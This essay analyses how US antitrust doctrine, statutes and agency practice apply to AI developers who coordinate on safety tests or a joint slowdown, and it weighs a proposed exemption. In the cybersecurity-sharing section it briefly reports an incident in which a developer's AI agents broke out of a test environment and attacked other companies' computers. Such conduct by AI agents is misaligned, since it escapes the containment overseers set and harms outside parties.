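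The Society also noted that Congress had told federal agencies to select engineers in the traditional way. Stevens replied that one buyer's decision not to seek bids does not entitle sellers to force that decision on all other buyers. So if the Pentagon refused to buy any model that had not been tested for eight weeks, developers could not use that policy to justify making every other buyer wait eight weeks.

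Only five justices joined the part of the opinion that sets out the rule. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, did not want to decide whether courts could ever consider benefits other than increased competition. He thought the ban was far too broad anyway, because it applied even when a client had given several engineers complete information about a project. A law review note, *Rethinking the Rule of Reason*, also calls the result "clearly correct" but describes the opinion as "an unqualified defense of competition". Developers can cite Blackmun's opinion, but trial judges must follow the majority's rule.

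### Safety as quality, and what buyers cannot see

The easiest way to fit safety into the rule is to call it a product feature. In Epic Games v. Apple, the Ninth Circuit accepted that Apple's control over iPhone apms made the phones more secure and private. The court counted this as procompetitive because customers wanted security and privacy, and because these features set the iPhone apart from Android phones. AI developers could similarly argue that customers want safe models.

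Apple, however, was restricting its own product in order to compete with other companies. If every phone maker had agreed on the same restrictions, security would not have set any of them apart. A developer can win customers who value safety without any agreement with its rivals, and Stevens listed safety among the qualities that improve when buyers can choose between competing offers. The argument therefore works best for something that developers cannot supply separately, such as a common test that lets customers compare their models. Rooney (2019) argues that a court comparing prices before and after a restraint should allow for any change in quality that came with it, which would help developers who agree on such a test.

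Developers might answer that customers cannot judge safety. A subscriber cannot see whether a company tested its model for six months or six days, so a careful company has higher costs without attracting more customers, and it may eventually stop being careful. The Supreme Court took a similar argument seriously in California Dental, where it thought that limits on vague advertising might help patients choose a dentist.

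But buyers' ignorance is usually a reason to give them information, not to take products away. The Indiana dentists who withheld x-rays from insurers said insurers who relied on x-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment patients needed. The Court considered this the same argument it had rejected from the engineers. If developers worry that customers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, they can publish their test results. This reply is weaker when the details of a test are dangerous, as they might be for a test about biological weapons, but even then a trusted tester could publish only a pass or fail.

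### Harm to people who are not customers

A better argument for developers is that most of the people a model might kill are not its customers. Suppose releasing a model now, instead of after more tests, is worth $100 million to the developer and $200 million to its customers, but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody uses the model in an attack that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, more than three times the benefit. Customers bear almost none of that harm, so they have little reason to pay for a safer model, and competition will not produce one.

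Lawsuits may not solve the problem either. If the developer has only $50 billion to lose, its expected liability is $50 million, which is less than the $100 million it gains from an early release. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality and consider it a market failure. An agreement to test before release could correct it.

The strongest objection is that unsafe bridges also harm people who did not hire the engineer. The Society's argument was about public safety, but Stevens rejected it, writing that judges cannot protect the public "by conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers". A judge would also have to estimate the chance of an attack. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the delay costs $300 million to prevent an expected harm of only $1 million. Experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by at least a factor of a thousand, and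 a trial is a poor way to resolve that disagreement.

Felstead argues that catastrophic risk may differ in kind from the risks that courts have considered. The argument has some merit. Stevens relied on a judgment by Congress that competition will "ultimately" produce better goods. That is plausible for cars, because after some crashes buyers avoid the dangerous model, victims sue, and regulators order a recall. These responses would come too late if the first accident killed a large part of the population.

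Still, this argument is stronger as a reason to change the law than as a defense under current law. The Court's rule does not depend on the size of the danger, and nearly any developer could describe its next model as potentially catastrophic. Hovenkamp suggests that a powerful enough threat might persuade judges. No existing doctrine supports this prediction about judges, but it may well be right if the evidence is strong and the danger is imminent.

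### Ethics codes and college scholarships

O'Keefe argues in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* that courts might be lenient with a profession's ban on unsafe AI. The argument goes back to a footnote in Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar (1975). The Supreme Court struck down minimum fees for lawyers in that case, but added that the "public service aspect" of a profession might require different treatment in another case.

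Stevens read that footnote narrowly. He agreed that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" competition. A norm against faking test results would do that, but a norm against building unsafe AI is harder to defend in those terms. It may also affect output, which O'Keefe says a rule must not do directly. Applying the rule of reason might not make such a norm lawful, since the engineers' defense failed under Stevens's account of that rule. The Court also upheld an order forbidding the Society to publish any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical. A professional body for AI engineers could face a similar order if it declared fast development unethical.

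The decision that helps developers most is *United States v. Brown University* (1993), from the Third Circuit. In 1958, MIT and eight Ivy League schools formed a group to coordinate financial aid. Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Brown University*, explains that they agreed to award aid only for financial need and to calculate need by the same method. They also met each year to agree on how much to offer students admitted to more than one of the schools. A talented student could not use one school's offer to negotiate a better one from another, and the government sued.

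The trial judge ruled against MIT after a shortened analysis. The Third Circuit reversed because he had not properly considered MIT's "procompetitive and social welfare justifications". MIT said the agreement left more money for poor students, so they could attend schools they could not otherwise afford. Judge Weis would have gone further. He thought the drafters of the Sherman Act would have been "quite astounded" to learn that it covered student aid, since Senator Sherman had seen no need to exempt temperance societies, churches or schools.

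Developers would have trouble using this case. The members of the group were nonprofit schools giving away money, whereas frontier developers sell subscriptions and answer to investors. MIT could also present its social benefit as a competitive one because poor students gained more schools to choose from, but a pause doesn't give anyone more models to choose from. Finally, the court only sent the case back for a fuller analysis and did not decide whether the benefits were enough.

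The Supreme Court has since become less receptive. In *Alston*, the NCAA also argued that serving education should count in its favor. Justice Gorsuch, citing the engineers' case, replied that the Court has regularly refused to relax the Sherman Act for restraints that supposedly serve important social goals other than competition. He added that Congress can change the law if it wants to treat college sports differently.

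In *Alston*, the Supreme Court left open whether a benefit in one market can excuse harm in another. The parties did not dispute that a court could weigh what fans gained from amateur sports against what athletes lost in pay, so the Court assumed that it could. Lower courts disagree on this question. In *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), the Seventh Circuit said that selling more hamburgers does not justify holding down restaurant workers' wages. In *Epic*, the Ninth Circuit called the law unclear and did not decide.

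Even if courts counted benefits in other markets, that would not help developers much in defending a pause. Fans and burger customers at least buy something in the other market, but a lower chance of a pandemic is not sold in any market.

### Why safety standards usually survive

Private safety standards are the best precedent for developers because they let competitors agree on what not to sell. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Justice William Brennan acknowledged that a standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". Most lower courts nonetheless apply the rule of reason, because a standard based on objective expert judgment can help competition. If every brand of electrical wire meets the same fire code, a builder can choose the cheapest, and an unknown company with a certificate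 can compete with a famous one. Justifying a standard by its benefits to competition fits the rule from the engineers' case.

Hovenkamp recommends this approach for AI in his essay of September 15, 2026, three days after Amodei called for slower progress. He thinks legislation is too political and too slow for a technology that changes this quickly. He disagrees with Lina Khan, the former FTC head, who believes existing law and the courts can handle dangerous AI products. He argues that such enforcement comes after the harm, and that if it were enough, it would be hard to explain why America has about 600 private standards bodies for products from building materials to medical devices.

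An industry-wide body will usually have market power, so under Hovenkamp's approach a case would depend on its conduct. His model is the refrigerator case, Eliason v. National Sanitation Foundation. The appeals court required the manufacturer to show that the foundation had discriminated against it, or that the foundation's conduct was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable", and few challengers can show either. Insurers often belong to such bodies and may refuse to cover products that fail the body's standard, so a private standard can have some force without a law.

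His proposal is sensible, but it requires experts who do not depend on the companies they judge, and the AI field may not have enough of them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises this problem with Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside developers. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If the industry's funders pay them just as well, they are hardly independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. The comparison may be unfair to particular evaluators, but a court would also ask what the experts earn and who might employ them next.

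### When a standard becomes a weapon

*Allied Tube* shows how competitors can manipulate a respected standard-setting process. The National Fire Protection Association had more than 31,500 members and published the country's most influential electrical code. In 1980 it was about to approve plastic conduit for wiring. Steel conduit makers and their allies recruited 230 people, including the wife of a sales director, to join the association and vote against the proposal. They spent over $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

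In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, the jury found that the country's largest maker of steel conduit had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The concern was real, since burning plastic might release toxic fumes in a high-rise. The jury still found a violation under the rule of reason and awarded $3.8 million before trebling. The Supreme Court reviewed only the company's claim to petitioning immunity, which it rejected. It said that private standards can help competition only if safeguards keep members with a financial interest from biasing them. AI developers who agree on a safety restriction therefore need a fair process for deciding on it, as well as a sincere belief in the danger.

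A standards body can be liable for what its volunteers do. In American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982), an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device also helped run the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He and the committee's chairman had the society send a letter suggesting that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, though it had gained nothing, because the men appeared to speak for it. An AI safety institute would run the same risk if a volunteer from OpenAI could use the institute's letterhead to warn hospitals about the dangers of Grok.

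The risk grows when other companies enforce the standard. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Co.* (1961), a maker of gas burners alleged that a trade association had refused it a seal of approval after tests that its competitors influenced. Two gas distributors then refused to supply gas for its burners. The Court said the company could not sell them "whatever may be their virtues", and let its case go ahead. Hovenkamp says that the Court came close to a per se rule for safety standards in those years and has since become more tolerant. But *Allied Tube* cites *Radiant Burners* for the point that competitors who jointly enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than those who only agree on one.

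Varney (1995), then an FTC commissioner, drew a similar line. She described a decision that found no violation because an institute's certificate brought only prestige and buyers did not require it. The restraint is much clearer when being denied a certificate prevents a company from selling a product that may well be safe. For AI, the equivalent of cutting off the gas would be an agreement among cloud companies not to run any model without the developers' seal.

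### Who should decide how safe is safe enough

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, has charged that safety claims can hide an attempt to exclude competitors. The administration made a similar accusation in October 2026. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow down together. *Allied Tube* is good evidence that safety claims are sometimes used to exclude competitors, and that a company can have both a sincere fear and a commercial motive. A court need not decide which motive was the real one if it can examine who wrote the rule and whom the rule excludes.

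Critics on the left are just as suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They accept some safety talks and propose a way to structure them until Washington provides better leadership. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, complains in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies announce they are building catastrophically dangerous products and then ask for immunity from collusion law. She is right that the request is odd, but the danger could be real even if the people warning about it have something to gain.

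The experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November mostly wanted courts to keep the existing rules. One argued that the engineers' case probably forbids weighing lost competition against safety, and that allowing it would invite companies to claim credit for every other fashionable social goal. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". A third thought developers had already shown they would not put safety first, and preferred regulation in advance. At least one wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. The Chamber did not name the experts, so it is hard to know how representative they are.

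The most persuasive of these points is that a safety defense would invite defenses based on other social goals. If a judge accepted human survival as a defense, oil companies that had jointly cut production to protect the climate would soon raise a similar one. Developers may still be able to work together without such a defense. Evan Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

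### A bioweapons test and a promise to go slower

Suppose four developers agree not to release any model that fails a test of whether it helps an untrained person make a biological weapon. A model that fails can go on sale as soon as it passes. Few subscribers would pay extra for this, so the argument that the rule improves product quality has limited force. The developers' best argument is that the rule is a safety standard. Independent biologists could write the test, any company could submit a model, and corporate customers and insurers could rely on the result without hiring biologists.

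Stevens left a small opening for them in a footnote to the engineers' case. He said that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety if they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or protecting the seller from liability. His example involved a single supplier, so it does not settle what competitors may do together. But the rule's effect on competition could be small. If one model in ten fails and a repair takes three weeks, the rule delays the average model by about two days, and a subscriber would struggle to prove substantial harm.

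The rule's details could still make it unlawful. A developer that sells access to its model can block dangerous questions with a filter, but one that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot stop users from removing the filter. If the test gave credit for filters, published models might fail where equally capable private ones passed. That could be a sound safety judgment, but it would also exclude some of the lowest-priced competition the four developers face, as the steel makers' vote did. The developers would need to show that people with no stake in the outcome had decided to give credit for filters.

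A general promise to progress more slowly has none of these advantages. It gives customers no information, and it delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. The delays also add up. If the four developers each lengthen the time between major models from 12 months to 15, each developer's first model arrives three months late and its fourth arrives a year late.

The Supreme Court has also rejected the reason for such a promise. Amodei wrote, in a passage that Karpf quotes with approval, that companies chasing profits can end up in "a race to the bottom" that makes serious harm from AI more likely. The engineers said much the same about competitive bidding, and it made no difference in their case whether low bids had led to dangerous buildings. Developers might likewise lose even if they proved Amodei right.

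## Legal routes that change the analysis

A court that follows the engineers' case will not count safety in a pause agreement's favor, but Congress, federal agencies and perhaps states can change the developers' legal position. Some of these routes only reduce what a losing defendant pays. Others defeat a lawsuit completely but generally require the government to do much more.

### Joint research under the 1993 Act

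Congress passed a law to protect joint research in 1984 because it worried that fear of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. If a project counts as a joint venture under the Act, a court must apply the rule of reason, even in a suit under a similar state law, and the companies don't need anyone's permission to get this treatment.

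Developers can also limit damages by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notice names the members and describes the project, and the government publishes a summary of it. A plaintiff who later proves that conduct within the notice was illegal recovers its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss.

Suppose a joint safety laboratory is worth $40 million to its members, and their lawyers estimate a 10 percent chance that a court will find it illegal and set customers' losses at $200 million. With treble damages, the expected cost is $60 million, so the members drop the project. With single damages, it is about $20 million, so they go ahead. Even then, they remain jointly liable, so one member could have to pay the whole $200 million.

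The Act's definition of a joint venture is broad enough for such a laboratory, since it includes experiments, systematic study and the exchange of research information. But it excludes several kinds of conduct that matter here:

- restricting how members market or provide their own products, with narrow exceptions mainly for what the venture itself develops or makes
- restricting members' production outside the venture
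- restricting members' other research, unless this is reasonably required to stop someone from misappropriating confidential information or the venture's results
- exchanging information about prices, costs or sales that the venture does not reasonably need
- dividing a market

The joint delay falls under the first exclusion, as does the promise not to release a model while a joint laboratory tests it. The compute cap falls under the third. Exclusion doesn't make the promise illegal. The developers can still defend it as an ancillary restraint, but under ordinary antitrust law, with treble damages if they lose.

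Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. He would require a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, and might confine the change to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. His proposal is sensible, but Congress would also have to change the exclusion for members' other research. Otherwise the Act would still not cover an agreement to stop training, even if it covered an agreement to delay a release.

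A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organizations that write standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies that take part. If OpenAI and Google used a standards body to exclude a rival, the body could limit the damages it owed by filing a notice, but the two companies would still owe triple damages.

### Asking the agencies first

Developers can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The answer, called a business review letter, states only what the department intends on that date, and the department remains free to sue later. According to its regulations, however, it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure.

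The FTC gives advisory opinions. The full Commission can answer novel or important questions, and its staff can answer others. The Commission may withdraw an opinion, but it will not proceed against a company that relied on the opinion in good faith and stops the conduct promptly once the opinion is withdrawn. A staff opinion does not bind the Commission.

Neither kind of answer binds a court or a private plaintiff. Even if the Justice Department had approved everything the *Buist* defendants allegedly did, the four subscribers could still have sued, though a judge might have found the department's reasoning persuasive.

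The department can also take too long to answer. In July 2020, it found that Avanci's shared licensing platform for 5G patents was "unlikely to harm competition" (International Center for Law & Economics [ICLE], 2026), about eight months after the company asked. Developers may release several models in that time. The agencies can move faster when they want to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they aimed to answer public health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

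Still, this route suits joint tests of unreleased models, which OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their 2025 exercise. The companies could specify which staff would see the results and promise not to share release dates. Several of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November favored review letters for safety cooperation, though one wished for more confidence in today's agencies. The department is much less likely to issue a favorable letter on a joint delay, because it would be approving an agreement not to sell.

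### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

Companies also used to have general guidance. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Under the guidelines' safety zone, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20 percent of each market it affected. The zone did not cover agreements that are illegal per se.

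The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them, arguing that they risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes. FTC commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, dissented. Holyoak said that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark". ICLE replies to the agencies that the guidelines never gave anyone immunity and only described which cases the government was unlikely to bring. That seems right, and it also means the guidelines gave companies little protection from private suits.

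On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance, and took comments until April 24. ICLE wants them to restore the 20 percent zone and add a 25 percent zone for research, as the European Union has. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, asks for safe harbors for AI research ventures and common safety tests, among other things. He argues that mistaken enforcement is especially harmful in a new industry because nobody sees the products and standards that companies abandon. His safe harbors would exclude naked agreements on price or output, and safety rules that are a pretext for a cartel.

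Market-share zones would do little for the leading developers. If four of them each have 15 percent of a market, their combined share is 60 percent, far above either threshold. Two small laboratories could use such a zone, but their cooperation would hardly slow the race. The agencies would help more by stating that they will judge joint safety tests under the rule of reason, whatever the members' market shares.

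Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, seemed to favor clear rules. In February he said enforcement works only when "the rules of the road are clearly outlined". In April he said his team wanted America to be an AI giant, but without unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Most of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November, almost seven months after the comment period closed, so the inquiry had apparently not settled the matter by then.

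### Sharing information about cyber threats

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and removed antitrust liability itself. Private companies do not violate the antitrust laws by exchanging information about cyber threats, or by helping each other prevent or investigate attacks, if they do so for cybersecurity purposes. They don't need approval for each exchange.

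The protection fits some AI incidents well. If one developer's agents break out of a test environment and attack other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, its engineers can warn other developers about the method. Felstead recommends that Congress expressly add AI to the protection, to remove doubt about other safety research. He is right to be cautious, because a finding that a model helps amateurs make a virus is about biology and would not obviously count as information about a threat to a computer system.

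Distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's, is a harder case. ICLE cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to help detect distillation. The companies were unsure how much the law let them share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act does not treat conduct as a cybersecurity threat if it only breaks a consumer service's terms of use. That exclusion might cover a company that opens thousands of ordinary accounts to copy a chatbot. If the company uses stolen passwords, developers that share information about it have a much stronger claim to protection.

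The Act does not permit price fixing, boycotts or the exchange of "information regarding future competitive planning". A developer can tell a rival how an attack worked, but the Act would not cover telling the rival that repairs will delay the developer's next model until June.

Congress has also renewed the Act only for short periods. It lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November and, early in 2026, extended it to September 30, 2026. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force remains protected, but anything they share after that date will be covered only if Congress extends the Act again.

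### Agreements that the government sponsors

Developers may not need a new law to pause development together, because section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor agreements among competitors. Only the government can start the process. The President, or an official acting for the President, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure.

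The sponsoring official then works out an agreement with the companies and certifies that it is necessary. After consulting the FTC chair, the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government supervises the agreement and keeps records of meetings. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense to civil and criminal antitrust suits, including suits under similar state laws. The company has to prove that the agreement covered its conduct, and it loses the defense if the plaintiff shows that it acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. The defense would not cover a side deal on subscription prices.

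The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment, and the Energy Department used it in 2025 for nuclear fuel. Both agreements were meant to increase supply, whereas a pause agreement would restrict it. Nothing in the section limits it to increasing supply, so the government could probably approve a pause if it considered an unreleased model a serious threat to power grids. The obstacle is more political than legal, because an administration that sees America's lead in AI as a defense asset would have to find that slowing down helps national defense.

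### When the government gives the order

If Congress requires every developer to test its models for eight weeks before release, a developer that waits is obeying the law and has not agreed to anything with its rivals. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in Fisher v. City of Berkeley (1986), where landlords argued that the city's rent control was a form of price fixing. The Court held that a limit the government imposes by itself is not concerted action merely because many companies must follow it. Because complying with such a mandate involves no agreement, a court does not need to decide whether the per se rule or the rule of reason applies.

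Developers may lobby for such a law together, because petitioning is protected. They would still be liable for any agreement that goes beyond the law. If the law requires an eight-week wait and four developers promise each other to wait twelve, the extra four weeks are a restraint they created themselves. A law that let a committee of developers decide how long all developers must wait would also be risky unless Congress clearly exempted the committee's decisions, because the companies would be setting the restraint themselves.

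Federal regulation can also displace antitrust law without an express exemption. In Credit Suisse v. Billing (2007), investors accused leading investment banks of conspiring over the sale of new shares. The banks allegedly made buyers promise to buy more shares later at higher prices, or pay unusually high commissions. The Supreme Court threw out the antitrust claims because they clashed with securities regulation. It considered four things:

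1. whether a regulator has legal authority over the conduct
2. whether the regulator actually uses that authority
3. whether applying both sets of laws risks conflicting demands
4. whether the conduct is central to what the regulator oversees

The Securities and Exchange Commission supervised share sales closely, and it allowed banks to have some discussions with buyers but forbade others. The Court thought that juries in antitrust cases would often misjudge which discussions were allowed, and that banks would then avoid even useful ones.

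Developers would struggle to use this doctrine without a federal regulator that has power over releases. An agency that tests models only when their developers consent would not meet the first condition. Even a powerful new regulator would not be enough if Congress added a clause preserving antitrust law, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Supreme Court held in Verizon v. Trinko (2004) that this clause ruled out implied immunity. Senators would probably insist on a similar clause in any AI law, given how they have reacted to the idea of an exemption.

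### What a state can authorize

States can displace competition too. Parker v. Brown (1943) concerned a California program that held back most of the raisin crop to keep prices up. Growers proposed the limits, but a state commission had to approve them. The Supreme Court upheld the program because Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain states. The output limit had national effects, since California grew almost all the raisins Americans ate.

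The Court added that a state cannot protect companies merely by authorizing them to break the Sherman Act. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal* (1980), it set a two-part test for when companies are protected. The state must clearly express a policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise what the private companies do. California failed the second part because it enforced the wine prices that producers set but did not check whether those prices were reasonable.

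Later cases made the supervision requirement stricter. In FTC v. Ticor (1992), the Court found that state officials' power to reject prices was not enough if they let the prices take effect without examining them. In North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015), it required supervision even of a state agency, because practicing dentists controlled the agency and had used it to drive out cheaper teeth-whitening providers. A state AI safety board made up mostly of developers' employees would also need supervision.

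Existing state AI laws fall well short of this test for a pause. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Each developer does this independently, and the law has no provision encouraging them to agree on release dates, so it fails the first part of *Midcal*.

California could instead pass a law that told developers to propose a joint testing period and gave a state office the power to approve, shorten or reject each delay after examining the evidence. This might well satisfy both parts of the test. The office would need enough experts to review the proposals properly, and Congress could override the law at any time. The law would probably also face a challenge from the Trump administration, which in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over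 state AI laws. Neither a successful state program nor any of the federal routes would protect developers from antitrust regulators abroad.

### The dispute over an exemption

Anthropic first asked regulators only to explain what safety coordination existing law allows, in a 2024 submission to a Commerce Department agency (quoted in Felstead). The waiver Amodei proposed in September 2026 would have covered only certain safety conversations. Law360 reported a later bid for a broad exemption covering a joint slowdown.

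A waiver for conversations would let developers compare dangerous test results and perhaps discuss how a pause might work. It might not cover an actual agreement to pause, which a broad exemption would cover.

Some senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption apparently did not survive later negotiations.

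Officials reacted badly to Amodei's request. On September 15, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. He did not name Anthropic and was giving a personal opinion, noting that President Trump would set AI policy (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His view is consistent with his 2024 dissent, because guidance explains existing law and an exemption changes it.

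The same day, two Republican senators rejected the idea at a Judiciary Committee hearing, according to a Politico account reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly and told any company about to destroy the world to stop. Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would consent. In October, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Congress had evidently not passed an exemption by mid-November, when the Chamber's experts were still debating whether it should.

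Cruz's reply doesn't address the developers' main argument, which is that a company that fears catastrophe can stop alone, but its rivals may carry on and the world may be no safer. Ferguson's suspicion is harder to answer, because if Congress regulates the pace of development, developers don't need an exemption to do what the law requires. Their best response is that Congress may take years to pass such a law, and Amodei thinks the danger could arrive within 6 to 12 months.

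Supporters of an exemption can also point to private lawsuits, which guidelines and review letters don't prevent. Their deterrent effect is easy to overlook because nobody can count the joint tests that companies didn't run for fear of being sued.

However, exemptions tend to last. Congress gave insurers a broad exemption in 1945 and did not remove most of it for health insurers until 2021. One of the Chamber's experts thought that a statute written now might soon be obsolete, and that agencies can more easily amend or withdraw guidance. This is a serious objection because AI changes quickly, although an expiry date in the statute would partly address it.

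An exemption for sharing test results and incident reports is much easier to justify than one for slowing down together. It would let developers warn each other while they still competed on price and release dates, and Congress could model it on the 2015 cybersecurity law. Under an exemption for slowing down together, customers would lose the competition that antitrust law protects, and the companies would choose how much of it to give up. Congress could reduce that danger by borrowing the safeguards in section 708, especially government approval, supervision and an expiry date.

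Anthropic has written, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Critics are right to worry about a cartel if developers decide all three under an exemption. If a public official decides them, Congress might as well require the pause, and that requirement would also bind developers that did not want to join.
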